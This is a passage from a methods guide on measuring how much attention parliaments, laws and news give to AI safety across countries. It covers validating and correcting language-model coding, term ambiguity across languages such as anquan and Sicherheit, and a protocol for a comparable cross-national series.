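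Classified spending falls outside even the broad total. The National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, take part in the federal computing research programme, but neither has its own line in the published budget tables. If a government moved its tests for AI-designed weapons from a civilian institute to an intelligence agency, the public figures would fall even though the testing continued. Countries that keep this work secret will also seem to spend less than countries that do it openly. Analysts can't correct for this missing spending, so they should label their totals as unclassified spending and treat a sudden drop with caution when responsibility for testing has moved to another agency.

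## Tests of validity and correction of coding errors

Most projects that code speeches, news or laws check their work by measuring whether coders agree. But coders can agree almost perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Even good coders make some mistakes, which distort the count of a rare subject like AI safety much more than the count of a common one.

### Consistent scores that don't match the survey

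The European Commission consulted the public on its plans to regulate AI between February 2020 and April 2021. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, collected 857 submissions. For 348 of these, they had both a free text and survey answers from the same stakeholder (a company, charity, public authority or private citizen).

Qwen3.5, a large language model, scored each text from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability. Five runs produced nearly identical scores. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from differences between texts rather than between runs, was above 0.99 for all three measures.

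The scores were almost uncorrelated with the survey answers. For safety, the correlation was 0.029 across 348 stakeholders. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.13, which is weak even at the top of the range. The next table shows the correlation between each model score and each survey answer.

| Model's score for the text | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
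|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.029 | −0.016 | 0.011 |
| Rights | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.162 |
| Explainability | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.096 |

If the scores measured the same things as the survey, the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right would be large and the others smaller. The model's rights score correlates more strongly with the survey's safety answer than the model's safety score does, though that difference could be due to chance. The rights score also correlates about equally with the answers on rights and explainability. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that the scores may reflect a general tendency to raise concerns about AI.

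Running one model five times on the same text is like asking one person to code it five times. Agreement between the runs shows that the model is consistent, but it may still be making the same error each time.

The mismatch also differed between types of stakeholder. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina converted the three text scores and the three survey answers to a common scale, averaged each set, and subtracted the survey average from the text average. Business associations had the largest gap, at +1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.33). Companies averaged +0.24, charities and other non-governmental organisations −0.15, and public authorities −0.70, though there were only 15 public authorities. Stakeholders in neighbouring countries also tended to have similar gaps, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several patterns at once.

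The common scale shows only that business associations rank higher for worry, relative to all stakeholders, in their texts than in their survey answers. They could be exaggerating their worries in public, but long position papers that discuss every issue the Commission raised could also produce this gap. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina describe several possible motives, including reputation and lobbying, and acknowledge that they can't tell from their design which ones apply. The gap also combines all three subjects, so it doesn't show how associations differ on safety alone.

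### Attention is not the same as concern

One objection to this comparison is that the prompt asked the model whether a text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the stakeholder was about them. A trade association might write ten pages about product safety because the Commission asked about it, and a citizen who is very worried about unsafe AI might write only about facial recognition. A low correlation between mentions of safety risks and level of concern would therefore be unsurprising.

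Batzdorfer and Santagiustina accept that the two procedures measure different things. They also tried a second prompt that told the model to predict the survey answers and gave it examples and a description of each point on the scale. The correlations were still only 0.046 to 0.163, which they take as a sign that the problem is more fundamental than the prompt's wording. But the objection largely stands, because the second prompt still told the model to give 0 whenever a text didn't mention a subject, so the terrified citizen would have scored 0 for safety under both prompts.

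If most survey respondents chose the highest answers, there would be little variation for any text score to match. The answers still seem to contain some real information, because stakeholders who reported high concern about safety also rated explainability about 1.0 to 1.4 points higher in the study's main statistical models. Some of that link could come from respondents who rate everything highly.

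The low correlation matters less to a researcher who counts attention, because CAP counts attention regardless of the speaker's attitude, and a score for mentions is closer to that than a survey answer is. But the study does rule out using such a score as a substitute for the survey. If safety scores rose in next year's submissions, a researcher could say that stakeholders were writing more about safety, but not that they had become more worried.

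The study also does not show that the model measured attention well. Nobody hand-coded the submissions for whether they discuss safety, so the model's scores for this can't be compared with human coding.

### How errors distort the count of a rare issue

Suppose members of a parliament give 10,000 speeches in a year, and 100 of them (1%) concern AI safety. A human or machine coder finds 90% of the safety speeches (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly leaves out 99% of the others (its specificity). Both figures would look excellent in a published study.

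The coder flags 90 of the 100 safety speeches, but it also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 others. It reports 189 safety speeches, or 1.89%, and fewer than half of those flags are right. The low precision is familiar from the debate studies, but the same errors also flatten trends:

| True share | Correct flags | False flags | Reported share | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 1.00% | 0% |
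| 1% | 90 | 99 | 1.89% | 48% |
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 2.78% | 65% |
| 4% | 360 | 96 | 4.56% | 79% |

When true attention doubles from 1% to 2%, the reported share rises only from 1.89% to 2.78%, an increase of 47%. A parliament that never mentioned AI safety would still appear to devote 1% of its speeches to the topic.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a model to code what British listed companies write about AI in their annual reports. One label was for harm, meaning a specific past incident that AI had caused. In a test on 474 passages, the model applied this label 40 times, always to passages that described no such incident. Jaworski and Sutton then reviewed by hand every passage in the collection with the harm label and found that only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm.

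Checking every flag removes the false ones, but it doesn't find the cases that the model missed. If researchers know the coder's error rates, they can correct for both kinds of mistake at once. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The observed share is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

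Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first year of the example, the formula gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89 = 1%. In the second year, it gives 0.0178 / 0.89 = 2%, so the correction recovers the doubling.

Researchers must estimate the error rates, and for a rare issue the corrected share depends heavily on specificity. Suppose they check 500 speeches that aren't about safety and find that the coder wrongly flagged 5. The estimated specificity is 99%, but the true value could plausibly be from 97.7% to 99.7%. With an observed share of 1.89%, the corrected share would be 1.7% at the upper end of that range and below zero at the lower end. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates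 to zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is small, as it is when coders are inaccurate. If sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 70%, the denominator is 0.3, so any error in the numerator more than triples.

The formula also assumes that the error rates apply to all the speeches being counted, including those from other years. Suppose the true share stays at 1% but specificity falls from 99% to 98%. The reported share rises from 1.89% to 2.88%, slightly more than if attention had doubled and specificity had stayed at 99%. Specificity is quite likely to fall like this when AI becomes a common subject, because false matches multiply, as they do in keyword searches. An analyst who measured specificity in 2022 and reused it for 2026 would mistake the added false matches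 for a rise in attention.

Measuring the error rates separately for each year solves that problem but adds uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) separately corrected each group it compared, and the confidence interval for the corrected difference included zero. A rise that looks clear in the raw labels can easily become indistinguishable from zero once each year is corrected separately.

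### Correcting machine labels with a random hand-coded sample

Two newer methods do not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In both, a model labels every speech, people code a random sample of the speeches, and the researcher uses the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the total.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) takes the average of the machine's labels and subtracts its average error in the hand-coded sample. Suppose people code 1,000 of the 10,000 speeches in the example. They would typically find 10 safety speeches. The machine would have flagged 19 speeches in the same sample, 9 correctly and 10 wrongly, and missed 1. It has therefore overcounted by 9 in 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from 1.89% gives 0.99%, very close to the true share. The method requires no assumptions about how the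 machine works or what kinds of mistakes it makes.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct each document's label instead. Their method is called design-based supervised learning, and its formula is:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of hand-coding

The second part applies only to documents that people have coded, and the others keep the machine's prediction. If people code one speech in ten, a speech the machine wrongly flagged gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1, or −9, and a safety speech it missed gets 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1, or 10. These values make sense only in a total, because each mistake in the sample stands for about ten in the full set. In the example, 189 flags, minus 10 for each of the 10 false flags, plus 10 for the missed speech, gives 99, which is again 0.99%.

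The full method trains a second model to predict the human label from the machine's label and other facts about the document. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for instance to test whether opposition members talk about AI safety more than government members do.

The correction works only if researchers know each document's chance of entering the hand-coded sample and that chance is never zero. Researchers therefore cannot check only the flagged speeches, or only those in a language the team speaks.

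Egami and colleagues tested their method, design-based supervised learning, on bills from the US Congress that trained coders had already sorted by topic. They had GPT-3 decide which bills were about the economy, then tested how that label related to a sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. In one version, only 10% of the bills were about the economy, so GPT-3's 90% accuracy was no better than labeling every bill as not about the economy. Only design-based supervised learning and using the hand-coded bills alone had little bias and gave trustworthy confidence intervals. When half the bills were about the economy, design-based supervised learning had a typical error 14% smaller than that of hand coding alone.

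They also estimated how common various categories were in other datasets, using 100 hand-coded texts each. On misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate, but its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time before correction and 96.2% of the time after. The corrected estimate's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand coding alone, so the machine labels helped only modestly.

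For a rare issue, machine labels can make the estimate less precise. In the example, using Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula to combine machine labels with 1,000 hand-coded speeches gives a margin of error of about ±0.70 percentage points. The hand-coded speeches alone give about ±0.62. Only 100 of the 10,000 speeches are about safety, and the machine mislabels 109, so correcting its labels adds more noise than the labels remove.

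*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the machine's labels, depending on how good they are. In the example, the best weight is a little under one half, and the margin shrinks to about ±0.48 points. This matters for trends. If people code 1,000 speeches in each year, the rise from 1% to 2% has a margin of about ±0.8 points, so it is distinguishable from no change. With hand coding alone the margin is about ±1.1 points, and it is not. (These margins are approximate, because the samples would contain only 10 or 20 safety speeches.)

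Researchers can improve the estimate further by hand-coding all 189 flagged speeches and a random 811 of the 9,811 others, which keeps the total at 1,000. They would then know that exactly 90 flags were right, and each missed speech they found would represent about 12 missed speeches in total. Most samples would contain zero, one or two missed speeches, giving estimates of 0.90%, 1.02% or 1.14%. Design-based supervised learning allows this uneven sampling because the researchers know every speech's chance of selection.

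### How the choice of model and prompt can change conclusions

Correction matters partly because good models don't all make the same few mistakes. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

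The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, the smallest ones about 50%, and labels assigned at random about 53%. On a task that sorts party manifestos into 46 issues, which resembles the coding of speeches by topic, the rate exceeded 65% for some models. A dishonest researcher could usually find a significant difference where the human labels showed none, since at least one combination of model and prompt produced one for 94.4% of those hypotheses.

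These figures probably overstate the danger for a careful team today. The best models in the test, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Baumann and colleagues also counted a conclusion as wrong if the result moved from just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance to just outside it, and errors were most common near that threshold. But errors were also common for large effects.

A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much its coding errors will bias a result, because it matters more which cases it gets wrong. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulate a drug trial in which the true effect is 1.0. A coder that was 85% accurate and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two coders that were about 94% accurate but missed more cases in one group than in the other produced worse estimates, 0.37 and 1.43. A model could similarly detect AI safety in speeches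 about national security but miss it in speeches about protecting workers, which would make some parties look uninterested in the subject.

Yang and Wang also reanalysed a study of Russian state television, which had found that it mentions Russian officials more in connection with good economic news than bad. They had eight models code the same reports. Coding by some of the models reproduced the result, but coding by two gave the opposite result. In a second reanalysis, of a reading programme in American schools, coding by every model showed that the programme worked, but the largest estimated effect was 84% higher than the smallest.

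The wording of the prompt can also affect the labels. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) cites a 2023 test by Reiss in which ten versions of the instructions for one task produced labels that agreed only moderately, with an average alpha of 0.43. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) finds that wording makes more difference when the task requires interpretation than when the model can rely on factual knowledge. Deciding whether a speech about chatbots is about safety or ethics requires interpretation.

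Safety training might make language models especially prone to miscoding texts about AI safety. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six tasks and found that some avoided labels for harmful content while others overused them, which distorted estimates of how common the content was. A model might make either error when coding a speech about terrorists using AI to create a virus.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) are more optimistic in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models and three doctoral students code the same 100 texts per study, using the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also tended to disagree with each other on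 the texts that divided the students. In one task, a clearer codebook raised agreement among the students from about 0.27 to 0.64 and improved the results of most of the recent models.

This is good evidence that much of what looks like machine error is really ambiguity in the text or the codebook. The comparison probably favors the models somewhat, since the students had no training on the codebooks and never discussed hard cases, so a trained team would have agreed with each other more often. The result also doesn't resolve Yang and Wang's objection, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make most of its mistakes on one party's speeches.

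The finding also shows a weakness in the correction methods, which treat the hand-coded labels as correct. If the sample's only coder thinks every speech about deepfakes concerns safety, the correction will adjust 10,000 labels to fit that view. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels.

Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous under a good codebook, from the share with none of the ambiguous texts counted to the share with all of them counted. If 80 of 10,000 speeches are clearly about AI safety and another 50 could be, the share is between 0.8% and 1.3%. If the range for the following year is 1.5% to 2.3%, attention has risen however one reads the ambiguous speeches.

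### The minimum validation for an AI safety series

A team that wants to publish a yearly series on attention to AI safety, and draw conclusions from its ups and downs, should do at least the following:

1. Have two trained people code the same sample without seeing the model's labels or each other's. They should settle disagreements only after calculating how well they agree.
2. Draw a new sample every year that includes speeches the model didn't flag, and record each speech's chance of selection. If AI safety is as rare as in the example, about 1,000 speeches a year would be enough, provided they include all the flagged ones.
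3. Publish the raw share, the error rates for each year, and the corrected share with its margin of error. If many speeches are ambiguous, publish the range as well.
4. Use the same version of the same model for every year. If the team switches to a better model, it should recode the old speeches too, because otherwise the switch could look like a change in attention.
5. Choose the main model and prompt in advance, then repeat the analysis with at least two other models and several wordings of the prompt, and publish all the results.
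6. Have the people code ethics and general technology policy as well as safety. If the model's safety label matches the human ethics code about as well as it matches the human safety code, it is probably measuring general worry about AI.

Two people who each code 1,000 speeches at three minutes a speech need about 100 hours in total. After that much work, a small team with ten years of debates to cover might reasonably ask whether it needs the model at all. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions, on average, than any method that used a model. The correction methods produced few false discoveries but missed many real differences. However, most of the categories in those tests were much more common than AI safety is likely to be. If a subject comes up in one speech in a hundred, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten examples. A model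 that flags most of the other relevant speeches saves the coders from reading all 10,000.

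## Building comparable data across countries

Two research teams can apply the same codebook correctly in two countries and still get figures that aren't comparable. Parliaments differ in what they publish and how they divide up their work, and many languages have no separate word for safety.

### Which records exist

Chueri and Törnberg included a country in their study of AI debates only if they could recover its official record speech by speech, with basic details about each speech. Of the 33 parliaments that qualified, 20 are European and two are African. South Korea is absent, although it has passed 17 AI laws, according to Stanford's AI Index. China, whose legislature publishes no full proceedings, is also absent. A dataset should mark such countries as missing, because a zero would mean that their legislators never discussed the subject.

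Chueri and Törnberg also use only plenary debates, in which the whole chamber meets, and only those from the lower house in countries with two chambers. This makes the records more alike, but it leaves out more in some countries than in others. A British series limited to the main chamber of the House of Commons would miss the House of Lords question about superintelligent AI and the Westminster Hall debate on AI safety. An American series limited to the House floor would miss the committee hearing at which a congressman played a clip from *The Matrix*. Denmark has only one chamber, so the lower-house rule excludes nothing there.

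Adding committee and upper-house records wherever they are available would make a country that publishes every hearing seem more attentive to AI safety than one that publishes none. It's better to keep lower-house plenary debates as the main series and publish the other records separately.

The definition of a speech also affects comparability. Chueri and Törnberg count each substantive intervention as one speech and drop procedural remarks and anything the chair says. But some transcripts may start a new entry whenever someone interrupts. If one of 100 long speeches is about AI safety, the share is 1%. If interruptions split every speech into five entries, and only two of the five from that speech discuss AI safety, the share falls to 2 in 500, or 0.4%. Joining entries by the same speaker in the same debate would prevent this.

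### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Bills vary even more than speeches. In the invented example below, individual legislators in country A introduce many short bills (known as private members' bills), while the government in country B introduces a few long ones.

| | Country A | Country B | Higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bills introduced | 1,000 | 100 | |
| Bills mainly about AI safety | 30 (3%) | 1 (1%) | A |
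| All sections in those bills | 4,000 | 5,000 | |
| Sections about AI safety | 120 (3%) | 250 (5%) | B |
| All bills passed | 50 | 90 | |
| Passed bills mainly about AI safety | 0 (0%) | 1 (1.1%) | B |

Country A has 30 AI safety bills with four sections each. Country B has one AI safety bill with 150 sections, and another 100 sections on AI safety in long bills about defence, health and consumer products. A count of AI safety bills misses those 100 sections.

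Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. A private member's bill is easy to introduce and rarely passes, so the number of bills is a fair guide to how many legislators want to raise the subject. The number of sections is a better guide to how much law the drafters have written about it. Section length varies between countries, so counting words instead would help, but only as a share of each country's total, because the same point takes more words in some languages than in others.

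How countries rank can also depend on whether the denominator is all speeches or only those on AI. Suppose one parliament has 10,000 speeches, of which 300 are on AI and 30 of those are on AI safety. Safety then accounts for 0.3% of all speeches and 10% of those on AI. If another parliament has 10,000 speeches, with 50 on AI and 15 of those on safety, the shares are 0.15% and 30%. The first parliament gives AI safety twice as much attention overall, but the second spends a larger share of its AI debate on safety.

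### Words for safety in other languages

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security, depending on context. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this ambiguity often blurs the types of extreme risk under discussion. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) gives the engineering example of "safety-security co-assurance" (checking both properties together), which becomes "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance" in Chinese.

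Zhao proposes that researchers use another word, *anbao*, for security, while keeping *anquan* in the official names of laws and standards. This would make new texts easier to code, but keyword counts of *anquan* would fall as writers adopted the new word, even if they discussed the same subjects.

Official translations don't always show which risks a term covers. In December 2024, Chinese AI companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, rendered as "AI safety and security" in the companies' English version. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against treating the pledge as evidence that China worries about the same risks as Western AI companies. A coder would have to read what the companies promised to test, because the title could refer to misaligned models, hacking or politically sensitive content.

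Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for differences in meaning by analysing policy texts from 2023 to 2025, reading the Chinese ones in the original. They measured which terms appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. These were the terms most closely tied to "safety" or *anquan*:

| Policy texts | Closest terms, strongest first |
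|---|---|
| European Union | health, security, trustworthy AI, information security, internal market |
| United States | robustness, reliability, risk mitigation, auditor, freedom |
| China | stability, evaluation and testing, rights and interests, threat, filing with regulators |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern fundamentally different things. This goes further than their evidence. "Security" is the second-closest term to "safety" in the European texts, but it can't appear beside *anquan* in the same way because *anquan* means both. The texts also differ in kind, from a binding European law to a Chinese diplomatic initiative. The table is still a good reason to read each passage before counting *anquan* as AI safety, since much of what the word covers in China seems to be social stability and control of online content.

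German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also mean both safety and security, as do the Portuguese and Swedish words that Spiekermann lists. Renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute reduces the matches in English searches, but a German journalist can translate both the old and the new name as *KI-Sicherheit*. Keyword counts could therefore show interest falling sharply in Britain and holding steady in Germany, even if people in both countries were still discussing the same topics.

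French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but writers don't divide them up consistently:

- ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, uses *sécurité* for protection against attackers. It puts wrong or made-up outputs under *sûreté de fonctionnement*, which it glosses as "safety".
- The International AI Safety Report's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025) has *sûreté* in its title and *sécurité* in the header at the top of the page.
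- A French library notice, Enssib's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, translates "safety and security" as *la sûreté et la sécurité*. A French framework from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has *Sécurité et Sûreté*, which reverses the two if the word order follows the English.
- France's institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, describes its work as security, but LNE (2025), the French testing laboratory that takes part in it, reports that it joined the international network of AI safety institutes.

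A French search therefore needs both words, and coders have to decide from the content which kind of risk a text is about. Zhao cites a test that works in any language, which classes a risk as safety if the system harms its surroundings and as security if the surroundings harm the system. By this test, a chatbot that encourages self-harm is a safety problem, and the theft of a model is a security problem. Coders need a separate rule for misuse, because Zhao puts it under security while the working definition counts dangerous capabilities as safety.

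### Coding the original text or a translation

Researchers can handle several languages in three main ways. They can code each text in its original language, translate everything into English and code that, or write a separate list of search terms for each country.

Coding speeches in their original language preserves the speaker's wording, including its ambiguities. Chueri and Törnberg gave Gemini the original speeches and had it write short English summaries so that people could check its work. Their main validation sample had 538 speeches, an average of about 16 per parliament. If each parliament contributed equally and Gemini missed half the relevant speeches in one of them, overall recall would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points. Gemini could therefore score well overall and still perform poorly in some countries.

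Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues report accuracy by language for four of the more than 20 languages in ParlaCAP. When GPT-4o assigned general policy topics, its average F1 was 0.74 for English, 0.72 for Serbian, 0.68 for Croatian and 0.63 for Bosnian.

Speakers of the last three languages can understand one another, so language probably explains little of the gap between Serbian and Bosnian. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that debates in the Bosnian parliament were less structured and had more borderline cases. A model tested on speeches from Spain could easily do worse in Argentina for similar reasons. Researchers therefore need a test sample from every parliament, even when several share a language.

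If a model is more accurate for one country than another, it can show a difference in attention where none exists. For example, two parliaments might each devote 1% of their speeches to AI safety, and the model might find 90% of those speeches in one and 60% in the other. Even if it flags no other speeches by mistake, the reported shares would be 0.9% and 0.6%, and the first parliament would appear to give AI safety 50% more attention.

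Translating everything into English lets one team read and search the whole collection. ParlaCAP, for example, includes a machine translation of each speech. But translation software has to render *Sicherheit* as either "safety" or "security", and an English-speaking coder can't tell from the translation that the German word could mean either. If the software usually picks "security", a search for "AI safety" will miss many German speeches on the subject. A coder who reads the whole translated speech is more likely to classify it correctly, since the rest of the speech usually makes clear what danger is meant.

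ParlaCAP's paired texts would make it fairly easy to measure how much translation affects coding. Bilingual coders could label a few hundred speeches on AI in each language, and a model could then code both the original and the English version. If the model made the same kinds of errors about equally often in both versions of a parliament's speeches, translation would be safe to use for that parliament.

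Country-specific term lists suit local vocabulary best. A German list needs *KI* and a French one *IA*, along with whatever words legislators use for chatbots and automated decisions. Chinese has no spaces between words, so Guo and Zhang had to give their software a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to help it split the text into words. But two lists rarely find the same proportion of relevant texts, so the number of matches is a poor basis for comparing countries. The lists work better for gathering candidate texts, which people or a model can then code in the original language.

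### Collections that cover countries unevenly

The American tilt of the AGORA collection is large. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) finds that the US Congress is the authority behind more than half of its documents. Collections with a wider reach can have the same problem in a different form. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a set of 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions, all but 47 of them apparently in English. Its three largest regions are:

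| Region | Jurisdictions | Documents | Documents per jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4 | 95 | 24 |
| Asia | 17 | 67 | 4 |
| Europe | 23 | 48 | 2 |

Of the 68 jurisdictions, 45 have only one document. If that document is about AI safety, the country's safety share is 100%; otherwise it is zero. The set was built to help software answer questions about regulation. One main document per country may be enough for that, but not for comparing how much attention countries give to a subject.

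A collection can also contain more documents from the country its compilers wanted to study in more detail. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, partly because it samples more Chinese companies and goes further back into Chinese regulation. The number of relevant quotes per document also depends heavily on document length. Neither figure is evidence that China discusses AI risks more than the United States does.

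*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) makes gaps in its coverage easier to check. Its dataset lists 101 laws, policies and other instruments, with titles in the local language, and the 144 bodies that administer them. It also gives 12 worked examples of excluded documents, with the step at which each failed to qualify. Someone who knows Brazilian law could use the same steps to judge whether a missing Brazilian document should have been included.

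Language and paywalls limit which articles news collections include. For their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found 178,172 articles from recognised news outlets but could download only 31,252 (17.5%). All were in English, which excludes the Hindi and Tamil press in India and the Zulu and Afrikaans press in South Africa. The results for those two countries therefore describe what English readers can get free online. More English articles would make the percentages more precise but no more representative of the national press.

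### Matching parties across countries

Researchers may also want to know whether left-wing parties discuss AI safety more than right-wing ones, which requires linking speeches to data on party ideology. Matching parties by name is unreliable because several countries have a Labour Party, parties rename themselves, and transcripts often use abbreviations. Party Facts, a database of political parties, solves much of this problem by giving each party an identifier that links its records in different datasets. ParlaCAP includes these identifiers and country codes from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, so researchers can add a party's ideology or a country's democracy score to each speech without matching names by hand.

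The identifier shows which party a speaker belongs to, but researchers still have to decide which parties in other countries that party resembles. Chueri and Törnberg recorded each speaker's party on the date of the speech, so speeches made before a member switched parties are still counted under the old party. They then sorted parties into seven families, including green, liberal and radical right, and left out any they couldn't place with confidence.

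About 85.5% of the speeches on AI and work came from the seven party families. The party comparisons exclude the other 14.5%, roughly 770 speeches. This is a sensible tradeoff for cleaner categories, but the loss may be uneven. A country with many independents or regional parties could lose far more than 14.5%, so researchers should publish the percentage excluded for each country.

### Keeping the data usable

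AI law collections change quickly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) went from version 1.24.0 on 16 January 2026 to version 1.30.0 by 16 June, and the file grew from 33.3 to 37.0 megabytes. Some of the additions may be older documents that annotators only recently reached, so two people who download the data five months apart can get different totals for the same year. Researchers should cite the version number and keep a copy of the file. Schwab and colleagues similarly warn that they may add countries and are still reviewing how they code several areas.

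Different teams can also produce different parts of one country's series. According to the Comparative Agendas Project, one team collected the Belgian data for 1988 to 2011 and a partly different team collected the data for 2011 to 2024. A jump in 2011 could reflect a change in Belgian politics or a change of coders. Having both teams code the same sample from that year would help distinguish the two.

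Licences limit what researchers can share. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues can publish full speeches because ParlaCAP has an open licence that requires only attribution. The Comparative Agendas Project encourages free use for research and other non-commercial purposes. But licences for commercial news archives commonly forbid republishing the articles. A team can usually still release each article's headline, outlet, date and codes, so that anyone with their own subscription can find the text and check the coding. Links alone are unreliable, since some of the pages Allaham and colleagues tried to download had already disappeared, so the team should keep a private copy of the text where the licence allows it.

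Researchers also have a good reason to withhold some data they are free to publish. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues share their hand-labelled test speeches only on request, because a language model trained on the answers would get an inflated score. But restricting access makes the labels harder for outsiders to criticise. A reasonable compromise would be to publish only half the test set. If a new model did much better on the public half, it was probably trained on some of the answers.

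Commercial models cause a longer-lasting problem because their owners can withdraw them. OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody can now repeat the coding in studies that used them. Chueri and Törnberg report using "gemini-3.1-pro-preview" on 6 and 7 July 2026, with randomness set to zero, and Allaham and colleagues give the exact version of GPT-4o. These details identify the model but don't let anyone run it after its owner withdraws it.

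If a team publishes its prompts and every label the model assigned, others can at least check the results against human coding. For a series meant to last decades, a model that researchers can download and store is safer. ParlaCAP's small classifier is one such model, and on the same test speeches its average scores are within about two points of GPT-4o's or slightly above them.

### A protocol for a cross-national AI safety series

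The following steps would produce a yearly series on AI safety in parliamentary speeches. With a different unit, they would also work for bills.

1. **Choose the records.** Use plenary debates in the lower or only chamber, cover the same months in every country, and join speeches that interruptions have split. Mark countries without suitable records as missing. Publish a list of exclusions with the reasons.
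2. **Put the new codes below an existing topic scheme.** Give each speech its usual CAP topic so that it fits the older series, then record whether it concerns AI. Below AI, add codes for safety, ethics and general technology policy. Below safety, add codes for loss of control, dangerous capabilities and malfunctions. A country with very few safety speeches can then publish a figure for AI as a whole and combine several years for the finer codes.
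3. **Allow several labels.** A speech on chatbots that encourage self-harm and collect children's data should get both safety and ethics. Publish the overlap too, so that nobody adds the two shares together and counts the speech twice.
4. **Search broadly in every language.** Have native speakers write the term lists, and include everyday words such as "chatbot" as well as technical ones. Don't require a word for safety. Check a random sample of the speeches that the search leaves out.
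5. **Train the national coders on a shared set.** Translate about 100 difficult speeches from several countries into every language, and have all the coders label them. CAP used British Acts of Parliament in a similar way to reconcile its national codebooks. Large disagreements would show that a rule means different things to different teams, or that a translation has gone wrong.
6. **Hand-code a random sample from each parliament in the original language.** Two people should code it independently. Use the results to estimate the model's errors in that parliament and correct its share, as with a single-country series.
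7. **Publish the uncertainty with each figure.** A table might give one country 0.8%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.2%, and another 0.6%, with a range of 0.3% to 0.9%. Those two countries should not get separate ranks. Chueri and Törnberg advise caution about national rankings even with their much larger dataset, because parliaments and their transcripts differ.
8. **Archive everything needed to check the result.** This includes the dataset version, term lists, codebook, prompts, model name, dates and labels, and the text itself where the licence permits.

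Hand-coding is by far the most expensive step. It takes about 100 hours per parliament each year, so 20 countries need about 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job split among people who read the right languages. A team with less money could code a third as many speeches each year and publish three-year averages, which would still show a lasting rise in attention but could miss a brief one.
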